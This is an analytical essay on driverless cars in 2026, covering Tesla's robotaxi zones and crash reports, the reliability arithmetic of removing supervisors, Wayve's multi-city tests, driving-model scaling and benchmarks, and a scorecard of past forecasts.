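The June 2026 figures come from iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026), which relied on Reuters. The first Houston zone was in the city's north-western suburbs, miles from downtown (Lambert, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, 2026). Service in Dallas began at about the same time.

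Tesla's first zone outside Texas opened in Miami on July 3, according to The News International's *Tesla launches 'Robotaxi' Service in Miami, expanding beyond Texas* (2026). Chen (2026) noted in *Tesla expands robotaxi service to small section of Miami* that Orlando and Tampa were next, and both opened in July. The Miami zone covered 59 square miles after an expansion in mid-November, according to Red Sidewalks' *Tesla says its driverless robotaxis now reach Miami Beach* (2026). Tesla plans to add the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, to the Miami service on December 10.

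Estimates of the fleet vary widely. Kothari's figure of 1,300 cars comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public data with user sightings. In early September, Texas had 420 Tesla robotaxis on its register. About 200 cars were cleared to run without supervision, and one community estimate put the number in active service at 85. Tesla has added cars since then, but a car seen once may not be carrying passengers every day.

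Permits partly explain where Tesla runs taxis without a driver. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its taxis still have a safety driver, as California requires. In *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, Lambert (2026) attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give the state the data it demands for higher levels of automation. Nevada regulators had approved up to 5,000 Tesla robotaxis for the county around Las Vegas by early September, but the area was still not among the six with service in late October.

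### Streets and hours outside the service

Tesla's taxis do not serve the whole area shown on the company's maps. Ethan McKanna, who runs Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026, tried the Houston service after its October expansion. The app rejected a pickup point he placed downtown, well inside the boundary. For another trip, it estimated a ride of about 40 minutes to go two blocks (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*). McKanna said that other companies' maps also include places they do not serve, but that Houston was the worst case he had seen.

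This is one rider's experience over a day or two, reported by a journalist who often criticizes Tesla. But McKanna recorded the refused pickup on video, and a shortage of cars is unlikely to explain the 40-minute quote, because it would lengthen the wait rather than the ride. A car with a passenger aboard could take the direct street unless the routing software excluded that street or made an error. In his report on the October earnings call, Lambert describes similar limits elsewhere, with the taxis keeping to slower roads, mostly staying off highways and avoiding the harder parts of town.

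Tesla has also limited the hours of service. In August it moved the end of service from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. without giving a reason. On September 4, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the next part of version 15 would make 24-hour service possible in about a month. The streets and permits don't change later in the evening, so his post suggests that the software was the limit. Charging may also have been a constraint, since AI唱反调 reports that Tesla was starting to use public chargers at night and building its own stations for the taxis.

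On the earnings call on October 21, 2026, Elluswamy said that customers' cars would be able to drive without supervision "somewhere around Q2 next year", with the same software as the robotaxis (Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Owners would add their cars to a fleet that Tesla manages, so at first the cars could drive themselves without supervision only where its robotaxis already operate.

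A year earlier, Musk had described a simpler plan, saying Tesla had millions of cars that "with a software update become full self-driving cars", according to CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript*. The new plan suggests that Tesla does not yet trust the same network to drive alone everywhere. Tesla may also want remote staff and recovery crews within reach of every driverless car, which would be a reason for zones even if the software were equally reliable outside them.

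Some Teslas will need more than a software update to run without a driver. In the question mentioned in Lambert's title, a shareholder said Tesla had acknowledged that cars with Hardware 3, an older onboard computer, cannot support driverless use. The shareholder asked when owners of those cars would learn whether they could have a free replacement. Tesla moved on to other questions without answering this one.

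### Ten million miles and the crash reports

The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced on December 2, 2026, may include supervised rides and testing before paid service began, as Kothari points out. Tesla's earlier totals make this likely. It reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in July and nearly 2 million in October, which works out to about 18,000 miles a day between the two reports. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles by December 2, the fleet would then have had to drive 130,000 to 190,000 miles a day, depending on whether the October total ran to the end of September or to the day of the call.

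With 1,300 cars, that would be about 100 to 145 miles per car per day. A busy taxi can drive that far, but every car would have had to be in driverless service for the whole period, and the fleet was still growing. The total is easier to explain if it includes supervised miles. By October 2025, Tesla's Bay Area cars had driven more than 1 million miles with drivers, and its Austin cars had driven a quarter of a million. Tesla described the Austin cars as operating without drivers, although it was still planning to remove safety staff from much of the city.

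Tesla also said in July that its unsupervised cars had had "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). But 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show much. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, people would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance, and a 29 per cent chance of none. Tesla also chose the word "notable", which has no fixed threshold. *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026), a news survey from the same month, described four more crash reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA for its automated cars, including one classed in the filing as a remote-operator collision.

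The Cybercab crashed eight times in about its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). We cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage, and a count of federal reports does not show who was at fault. Many reported crashes are also minor. If the proportion were the same as in Teoh and colleagues' review, about two of the eight would be serious enough to report to the police.

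Remote staff also make the figures harder to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a blogger critical of the company, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. Tesla allows staff to drive a car remotely at low speed, so a remote operator may have caused a crash on a driverless trip, or may have had to help a car complete a trip without one.

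Motorhead also examined crashes of customers' cars that were using Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Between January and September 2026, airbags deployed in 414 such crashes off highways, up 186 per cent from a year earlier, and in 536 on highways, up 160 per cent. Motorhead concluded that crashes grew faster than mileage, while Tesla says that FSD has far fewer major collisions than human drivers.

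Part of the increase may come from where people use the system. In Tesla's reports, city driving rose from 36 to 42 per cent of FSD miles. If a city mile were three times as risky as a highway mile, this change would raise the overall crash rate by about 7 per cent, even with identical software. This is covariate shift, but it is too small to explain a large rise. The totals may also combine FSD with the older Autopilot, and they include crashes that other drivers caused.

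Reports of deaths are also hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in the federal data, but redactions hide much of what happened. A report that the system was on does not show whether it caused the crash, whether the driver had time to respond, or whether anyone could have avoided it.

Miles between interventions would be a more useful measure than crashes, because supervising drivers prevent many crashes. Tesla's Bay Area service does not have to give California the data required of more automated systems. Volunteers log their own interventions online, but they choose their routes and decide which interventions were critical. Their logs are better for comparing software versions than for predicting how a car would perform with nobody aboard.

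### Why supervised reliability is not enough

Suppose FSD makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to correct it two or three times a year, and could still find it very useful. A fleet of 1,300 driverless cars, each covering 100 miles a day, would make 26 such mistakes a day with nobody in the car to correct them.

Not every mistake injures someone. Let f be the number of dangerous mistakes per million miles, s the share that the driver corrects, and c the chance that an uncorrected mistake causes an injury crash. The rate of injury crashes from these mistakes is

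f × (1 − s) × c

As an invented example, if the software makes one dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles, f is 200. If drivers correct 99 per cent of those mistakes and 5 per cent of the rest cause injuries, the supervised rate is 200 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.1 per million miles. With no driver, s is 0 and the rate is 10, about three times the human benchmark for Austin. The software could make only one dangerous mistake about every 15,000 miles to match that benchmark, and only one every 96,000 to match Waymo's record in Austin. Whenever drivers correct 99 per cent of mistakes, removing them multiplies the crash rate by 100, whatever the other inputs are.

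This also makes supervised mileage weak evidence about where a car can drive alone. If the software made twice as many mistakes in Houston as in Austin, the two cities' driverless crash rates would differ by 10 per million miles, but their supervised rates would differ by only 0.1, which customers might never notice.

Supervised driving can become more dangerous as the software improves. If FSD made half as many mistakes, but drivers paid less attention and corrected 95 per cent of them instead of 99, the rate of uncorrected mistakes would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

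### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Drivers can correct only the mistakes they notice in time. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation after four reports of FSD crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on March 18, 2026, and expanded it to about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

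FSD has a system meant to warn the driver when the cameras' visibility is poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars. The regulator also suspected that there were more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for similar ones. It planned to examine six more incidents.

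According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually comes before a recall, although NHTSA can still close the case without a recall. On July 2, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. It asked why a 2024 update had changed a warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also asked whether several public claims were accurate, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

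NHTSA asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla had used to train and test the warning system. If there were few, the system may have failed because of distribution shift: these conditions were rare in its training data, and more clips should help. But glare from low sun is common, and a fleet of millions must have recorded it many times.

The cameras may not capture enough information. If glare turns part of an image white, the image can look the same whether the lane ahead is empty or contains a stopped car. In the notation used earlier, the input x is identical but the right response y differs. More images of the same kind cannot help the network distinguish the two cases. The network can learn to slow down, or the car can carry another sensor that tells them apart.

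To handle glare, Tesla uses the camera's raw light measurements, a method it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that this eliminates the loss of performance in glare. Raw measurements can preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but they cannot show a car hidden by thick dust.

Tesla's critics say it should have kept radar, which works through fog and dust. NHTSA has asked for all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", but has not published the document. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), citing Electrek, says engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It says he later conceded in a private message that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but thought no good enough radar was available. This account is third-hand, though it fits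 the concerns NHTSA raised.

Supporters of using only cameras argue that people drive by sight and that cheaper cars produce more data from more places. More data helps with unusual objects and streets, while extra sensors help when the camera image is poor, even on a familiar street. Tesla can suspend its taxis in fog or a dust storm, but a geofence offers little protection from glare because low sun affects Tesla's zones on most clear mornings and evenings.

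### Whether Tesla tunes its system to each zone

The routes in Houston suggest that Tesla decides street by street where its taxis may go. That is a form of local preparation, even if every car runs the same network. Tesla may use supervised drives to find the streets where the existing network does well and exclude the rest, so the routes do not show that it trains the network further on clips from each zone.

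Tesla opened service in five new metropolitan areas between April and July 2026 without the detailed survey that Waymo makes, which supports Tesla's claim that its general system needs little local work. But the first zones were small, and a company can open in many cities by choosing the easier streets in each, without showing that its software can handle the harder streets.

Tesla also has too few driverless miles to justify each boundary from them alone. The 2 million unsupervised miles it reported in October average about 330,000 per metropolitan area. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was no worse than Waymo's human benchmark for Austin. Tesla must therefore have relied mainly on supervised driving, simulation and its engineers' judgement to decide where its cars could drive alone.

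A better test would compare how often drivers correct the same version of FSD inside a zone and on similar streets just beyond it. If the rates were equal, the boundary would reflect the number of cars, the support staff or the amount of testing rather than local training. If drivers intervened much more often outside the zone, even data from millions of cars would not have removed the need for local preparation.

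## Wayve and other attempts to drive without local preparation

Tesla's customers had driven almost everywhere before its driverless taxis arrived, so Tesla's taxi zones do not show how a general model performs in a place it has no data from. Wayve, a British company, tried to test this in 2025 by taking one end-to-end model to hundreds of cities, many of which barely appeared in the training data, without high-definition maps.

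### One model in 90 cities

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the first stage, which covered 90 cities in 90 days across Europe, North America and Asia. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours under human supervision, half of that time in dense urban areas. Wayve did not retrain the model between cities, write code for particular regions or confine the cars to a geofence.

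The training data came from Wayve's own fleets in London, Stuttgart, Tokyo and the San Francisco Bay Area, and from carmakers and other fleets. The model had only sparse data from these partners for 47 per cent of the cities, and none for 14 per cent, or about 13 cities. Wayve (2026) later reported a total of more than 500 cities in a single year.

A city with no data may still resemble a city with a lot of it. Fabris's slides about Wayve list Minato in Japan among the cities with no data, but Minato is a central ward of Tokyo, where Wayve's own fleet collects data. Driving there probably required more interpolation than extrapolation. Varese in Italy, also on the list, is a harder test because Wayve's own fleets operated in other countries.

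Wayve reported the tour's hours and locations but not how often the supervisors had to take over. The tour therefore shows that the model can drive in new cities under supervision, but not how much worse it drives there than in London. It was also too short to show that the model can drive safely without a supervisor. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 200,000 miles, or about 2,200 miles per city. Even if there had been no injury crashes, the rule of three would only give an upper limit of 15 per million miles, more than four times Waymo's human benchmark for Austin.

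Wayve has published more about how much local data a new country needs. It began driving in the United States in October 2024, which involved a concept shift from driving on the left to driving on the right. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that 500 hours of American data still brought the model close to its performance in Britain. Ten cars driving eight hours a day could collect that much in about a week.

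American data also helped in Germany. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, a model trained on British and American driving had a lower loss (a measure of prediction error) on German roads than one trained on British driving alone, before either had seen German data. This may be partly because Germans and Americans both drive on the right.

### Supervised rides in London

Wayve's passenger service still has a driver. Ingham (2026) reported in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* that Transport for London, the city's transport authority, licensed the cars for supervised trips in August 2026. Rides began through the Uber app on September 3. Nordqvist (2026) wrote in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that the approval covers up to 15 cars for one year, and that the cars can travel anywhere in London except its airports.

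London is one of the cities Wayve knows best, so a lack of local data is unlikely to be why its cars there have drivers. The law is a more obvious reason, since the approval covers only a supervised trial and no company had used Britain's permit route for driverless pilots by early September. Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads* (2026) calls the use of a driver "a deliberate sequencing strategy" rather than a technical limitation. Outsiders cannot check that judgement without knowing how often the London drivers intervene.

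Wayve's contracts make it less urgent for the company to remove the driver. Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis invested in its $1.2 billion funding round in February 2026, and it plans to put driver-supervised software in consumer cars from 2027. A carmaker can sell such a system in many countries, relying on owners to correct its mistakes.

Driverless service is a longer-term aim. Futurum lists a plan with Stellantis for driverless taxis, an agreement with Uber covering 12 markets, and a Nissan LEAF service in Tokyo due to begin in late 2026. Mercedes-Benz is also working with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Anderson (2026), in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia*, reported in October that the carmaker was adopting NVIDIA's onboard computer to help it reach Level 4.

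### How errors fall with more data and computation

Wayve's approach depends on errors continuing to fall as a model learns from more driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues measured this trend at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models to predict how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models received the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent positions of other road users, so the study covers prediction and planning but not perception.

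The prediction loss followed the formula

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and L∞ is a level that the loss approaches but never passes. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 2, L∞ is 1 and b is −0.1. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss to 1.79, and a hundred times as much lowers it to 1.63. Each further gain costs more than the last.

To make the best use of ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, which helps because a small model can run quickly on a car's computer.

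Baniodeh and colleagues also let the models drive in 30-second simulated scenes. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made far more or far less progress than the human driver had. The failure rate fell as computation increased, again levelling off towards a constant. That constant may reflect the real unpredictability of traffic, which no amount of data can remove. It may also come from the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, or the simple description of each scene.

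In one of their smaller experiments, models that learned only from the movements of other road users could also predict the path of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others was as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. A few cars in a new city could therefore gather useful data from the traffic around them. But the same cars recorded both kinds of data, so recordings from other sources may be less useful.

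These curves describe average driving, and most of the examples show ordinary behaviour such as going straight, so a model can keep improving on average and still fail in rare scenes. The study measured the effect of scale and did not measure how well a model transfers to a city outside its training data.

NVIDIA kept its test regions separate from its training regions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that increasing the training data for a small driving model from 100,000 video clips to 2 million reduced the error in its predicted path by 14 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from the first 500,000 clips. The other 1.5 million reduced the error only from 0.880 to 0.874 metres. The researchers held the model's size and the number of training steps fixed, which may have limited what the model could learn from the extra clips.

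### Generated experience

Developers can try to generate dangerous events that a fleet rarely encounters by using a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will continue, given what the car has sensed and what it does next. The driving model can then run closed-loop inside the generated scene. Engineers can also change the scene, for example by adding snow to a dry street or a stopped truck to an empty lane.

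Wayve calls its world models GAIA. *Wayve* (2026), an unofficial compilation, describes the third version as a 15-billion-parameter model for safety evaluation. Waymo introduced its own world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images.

Other simulators reconstruct recorded drives, which gives realistic images but less freedom. *Alpamayo-R1* used one called AlpaSim and excluded any incident in which the car had moved more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the images could become unreliable. These simulators can therefore produce only variations on recorded events.

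Like DAgger, training in simulation can teach a model to recover from its own mistakes. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that this training improved a small model's closed-loop driving by 48.9 per cent over the best version without it. The gain on real roads may be smaller, because a model can learn to exploit the simulator's simplifications.

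A harder problem is that a simulator may not produce events nobody thought to include. If a world model generated events at their natural frequency, one that happens once in 100 billion miles would appear about once in 100 billion simulated miles. Developers therefore make rare events more common, usually by choosing which ones to simulate. An automatic search for scenes in which the car drives badly can find combinations that no engineer listed, but someone still has to define what counts as bad driving.

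Collisions are easy to define, but some of Waymo's failures were not collisions. In a simulated traffic break, a car that overtook the weaving patrol car without touching it would pass unless an engineer had written the scoring to penalize overtaking. A simulation of one car at a dark traffic signal would probably not have revealed the San Francisco backlog, which arose only when many cars sent requests for help at once.

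World models trained on general video can generate scenes that no test fleet has recorded, which widens the range of training examples. But a generated flood may look right and still have the wrong depth or current, and the car would then learn the wrong response. Waymo relies heavily on simulation but warns that simulations, like human supervisors, may "unconsciously smooth over" situations that a driverless car would have to handle.

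### Describing a scene before choosing a path

A vision-language-action model is meant to use knowledge from outside driving, such as what a fallen ladder is, to handle unusual scenes for which driving examples are missing. Developers start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images, and then train it on driving, often with written explanations of what the driver did and why. On the road, the network produces a short description of what matters in the scene, and a second network turns the description and the images into a path.

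*Alpamayo-R1* tested whether the explanations help. NVIDIA had 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries, and it wrote or generated explanations for 700,000 clips. On hard cases, a model that explained its decision had an average path error of 0.868 metres over about six seconds, compared with 0.994 for one trained only on paths. That is about 12 per cent lower, compared with a 5 per cent reduction on ordinary clips. These errors are for the best of six proposed paths, but a real car has to choose one without knowing which is best.

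The closed-loop results were less clear. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road 11 per cent of the time, down from 17 per cent. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, a difference of about one scene. A score that counted only the encounters the car was responsible for barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87.

A model can also give a correct explanation and still drive wrongly. When researchers rewarded the model only for good explanations, the quality of the explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the car's planned movement fell from 62 to 53 per cent. Adding a reward for matching the planned movement raised that share to 85 per cent. In one example, the model at first missed the barriers at a construction site and described smooth traffic on a wet road. After the extra training, it mentioned the cones and planned to move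 right.

Newer versions are larger but not much better at choosing paths. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters, in August 2026. Its path error on hard clips was 0.911 metres, compared with 0.916 for a predecessor with 10 billion. In 913 simulated scenes it scored 1.50 to the predecessor's 1.37, but the margins of error overlap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is not designed for driving, scored 0.502 to Alpamayo's 0.433 on a test of reasoning about unusual road scenes. This supports the idea that general training helps a model understand such scenes, which is only part of driving.

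Speed is another constraint. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow to control a car directly. NVIDIA's small version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels up to 3.8 metres. To save time, it writes an explanation only when one is needed. The model therefore has to detect unusual scenes, which the uncertainty scores failed to do on Yandex's data.

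### Scores on a test made of rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Waymo test built from unusual scenes. An automatic search of 6.4 million miles of driving kept 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers reduced that to 0.03 per cent. The test has 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, of scenes such as animals on the road, construction sites and cyclists losing control. A model receives the camera images and outputs a path for the next five seconds.

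Trained raters first score three possible paths for each clip. A path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for each problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Paths that the raters consider safe and feasible score at least 6. If the model's path stays close enough to a rated one, it receives that path's score. As it moves further away, its score falls quickly, to a minimum of 4.

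The highest published score in the study was 7.986, from a model called Poutine that generates written reasoning. This average does not show that the typical path was safe, because a model could reach it by scoring 9 on most clips and the minimum of 4 on about a fifth of them. Some of the low-scoring paths might be safe ones that no rater had considered. But at normal speeds, a path can be up to 1.8 metres to the side of the best one after five seconds and still receive full marks, and that distance could be enough to hit a cyclist.

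Reasoning in words may not explain Poutine's lead. Two other models that reason in words scored 7.556 and 7.736, while two diffusion models without it scored 7.717 and 7.779. Poutine's developers also used the test's scoring method as a reward in training. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, found that results vary more among language-based models than among models that go straight from images to paths.

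A rough calculation shows how well a driverless car would have to handle such scenes. If they make up 0.03 per cent of miles and each lasts 20 seconds at 25 miles per hour, a car meets about 2,200 of them per million miles. If, as in the earlier Tesla example, 5 per cent of uncorrected mistakes cause an injury crash, and the car makes no mistakes elsewhere, it could mishandle about 3 per cent of these scenes and still match the human benchmark for Austin. To match Waymo's record there, it could mishandle only 0.5 per cent.

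The test cannot show whether any model is that reliable, partly because it is open-loop. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the resources needed to simulate realistic sensor data.

### Whether broad training can replace local preparation

Broad training can help a network drive on new streets without making it better at extrapolation, by adding enough varied examples that a new street is close to some of them. Wayve's German result fits this account, as do the earlier simulator tests in which general image features removed most of the performance loss from changed conditions. If broader training continues to have this effect, moving to a new city will matter less and less, and Marcus's objection will apply mainly to events that are unusual in any city.

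But no company has yet shown that its cars can drive reliably without a driver outside a prepared area. Wayve's cars have human supervisors even in London, and Tesla limits its driverless taxis to set zones. By 2024, Xpeng and Huawei had introduced systems that drove in Chinese cities without high-definition maps, but a driver had to supervise them. Pony.ai, another Chinese developer, runs taxis without drivers, but only in four cities.

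This lack of proof is weaker evidence than it seems, because regulators may not permit such a service and companies may not want to run one. Wayve can earn money from supervised software without paying for remote staff and recovery crews. Its London service is more informative, because Wayve has plenty of local data there and has still not shown that its cars can drive alone.

A model can also transfer well to a new city and still be too unreliable. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake every 5,000 miles at home and every 4,000 in the new city. Distribution shift raises its error rate by only 25 per cent, but even at home that rate is three times the one mistake per 15,000 miles that matched human drivers in the Tesla example. The company operating it would still have to choose which streets its cars drive on, as Tesla does.

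## Forecasts of driverless cars and what was inferred from them

Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a car that could drive in any condition and on any road by about the end of 2017, according to Korosec's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (2015). Nine years after that date, nobody sells one. His doubters were right about that, but some of them also expected driverless taxis to arrive much later than they did, and some concluded that human-level AI must be far off too.

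### Forecasts and outcomes

Forecasts about "self-driving cars" refer to at least three different achievements: a driverless ride somewhere ("ride" in the table), a driverless service in many cities ("cities"), and a car that can drive anywhere a person can ("anywhere").

The same scoring rules apply to optimists and sceptics. A forecast that something would happen by a date is right if it happened by then, and a forecast that it would happen no earlier than a date (NET) is right if it had not happened before then. Cars that receive remote advice count as driverless.

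On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since, most recently in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026). His earlier essay *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) recalls promises by Musk and by Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless car project. Fortune (2017) reported Musk's remark about sleeping in cars. In *self driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described bets he made in 2016 and lost. Marcus made his forecasts in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, after Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, disclosed how much remote help its cars received.

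| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Urmson | His son would not need a driving licence in 2020 | Anywhere | Missed |
| December 2015 | Musk | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Anywhere | Missed |
| Early 2016 | Metaculus users | 35 per cent chance of fully autonomous cars by 2018 | Anywhere | Did not happen |
| Early 2016 | Christiano | Even odds on driverless ride services in 10 US cities by July 2023 | Cities | Not in time; happened in 2026 |
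| 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | "a majority" of Lyft rides in driverless cars "within five years" | Cities | Missed |
| October 2016 | Musk | Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without "a single touch" | Ride | Missed |
| 2017 | Musk | Two years from "sleeping in our cars" | Anywhere | Missed |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Taxis between fixed stops in a major US city, NET 2021 | Ride | Missed narrowly, if Phoenix's suburbs count (2020) |
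| January 2018 | Brooks | Taxis with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" in a major US city, NET 2032 | Ride | Missed; San Francisco by 2024 |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Taxis in 10 major US cities, NET 2025 | Cities | Right; happened in 2026 |
| January 2018 | Brooks | Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, NET 2028 | Cities | Open; Waymo is in 15 |
| April 2019 | Musk | "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Cities | Missed |
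| 2019 | Brooks | "zero" driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Ride | Right |
| March 2022 | John Carmack, betting against Jeff Atwood | Level 5 cars commercially available in major cities by January 1, 2030 | Anywhere | Open |
| Late 2023 | Marcus | Private cars working as driverless taxis: "not happening this decade" | Ride | Open |
| Late 2023 | Marcus | People would see the industry "in a few years as an epic fail" | Cities | Wrong so far about Waymo |
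| July 2025 | Musk | Driverless taxis for "half the population of the U.S." by the end of the year | Cities | Missed |
| January 2026 | Musk | "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year | Cities | Due December 31; six metropolitan areas in late October |

Other executives besides Musk also promised too much. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reviewed 20 forecasts executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Cruise's chief executive announced a mass-producible driverless car in September 2017, but General Motors closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Musk has been wrong the longest, and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) put his dates for unsupervised driving about a decade off.

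Some of Marcus's best-known statements, such as his 2016 comparison of Palo Alto with New York and his 2024 argument about outliers, gave no date by which to judge them. In August 2023, when California let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco, Marcus called scaling up in this way an accident waiting to happen. Within months, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and the company suspended its service. His warning was right about Cruise but has so far been wrong about Waymo, given the crash record described earlier.

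Counting hits and misses favours the sceptics, because a "no earlier than" forecast can be wrong only if the technology arrives early. Someone who said "not before 2050" about every technology would be right about most of them for decades. Comparing the size of each error is fairer. Musk's 2015 forecast is nine years overdue. Christiano's forecast of ten cities came true about three years late. Brooks's forecast for taxis with free choice of destination was eight years too pessimistic, as he noted himself.

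### How the definition changes who was right

Sceptics' forecasts were least accurate on driverless rides. Brooks did not expect an ordinary taxi service without drivers in any major city before 2032, but San Francisco had one in 2024. He does not fully accept that he was wrong, because people can remotely help Waymo's cars. Marcus likewise called remotely assisted driving "basically just driver assist, but with the assistant outside the car". Under that definition, no driverless service exists and almost every sceptical forecast was right. But the comparison with driver assist fits Waymo poorly, because the company has far too few remote staff to watch every car.

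Brooks relaxed his definition for the 50-city forecast to count services with remote help. This makes the forecast easier to prove wrong, but it will probably still hold. When he scored it in mid-2026, he expected Waymo to end the year in ten cities and thought it could not grow fivefold in 2027. Waymo reached 15, but would need to add 35 more in about a year to reach 50. He was too pessimistic about Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that it was "not on a path to becoming a real service", but by October it was running taxis without drivers, though only in small zones.

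Christiano, a moderate optimist, and Brooks, a sceptic, came about equally close in forecasting when driverless services would operate in many cities. Waymo admitted its first public riders in a tenth city on February 24, 2026, and its service was open to everyone in ten cities by August 20. The first date was two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline, and the second was just over three years after it. Both were one to two years after the earliest date Brooks allowed. Christiano's later forecast was better. In July 2023 he gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for public service in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo reached that number in April 2026, counting cities where riders still needed an invitation.

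Every forecast that cars would drive themselves anywhere has failed once its date arrived, and the remaining ones fall due around 2030. Atwood announced his $10,000 bet with Carmack, a fellow programmer, in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. On a similar question, users of the prediction market *Will Level 5 self driving cars be available by (YEAR)?* gave a 48 per cent chance for 2029 in mid-2025. That autumn, the median forecast for Level 5 on the website Metaculus was August 2029. This median appears alongside zavaindar's *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (2015), the question in the table to which Metaculus users had given 35 per cent. Users answering Anthony's question (2017) about when half of new US cars would be fully autonomous expected this around the end of 2031, which would now require sales to go from nothing to half the market in five years.

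### Why the optimists were early

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. He said each further nine takes about as much work as the last.

Going from 99 to 99.9999 per cent looks like finishing the last 1 per cent of the job. But it means cutting failures from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, which is a factor of 10,000, or four more nines. If each nine takes an amount of work w, reducing the failure rate from p to q takes

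w × log₁₀(p/q)

If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, a developer with a 99 per cent system has done a third of the work needed to reach 99.9999 per cent. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, four more would take about 7 to 10 years.

Six nines is roughly the right target if reliability is measured per mile. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes in Austin corresponds to about five and a half nines. Karpathy was unsure how many nines Tesla had gained and did not name a unit, so the timescale is only a rough guide.

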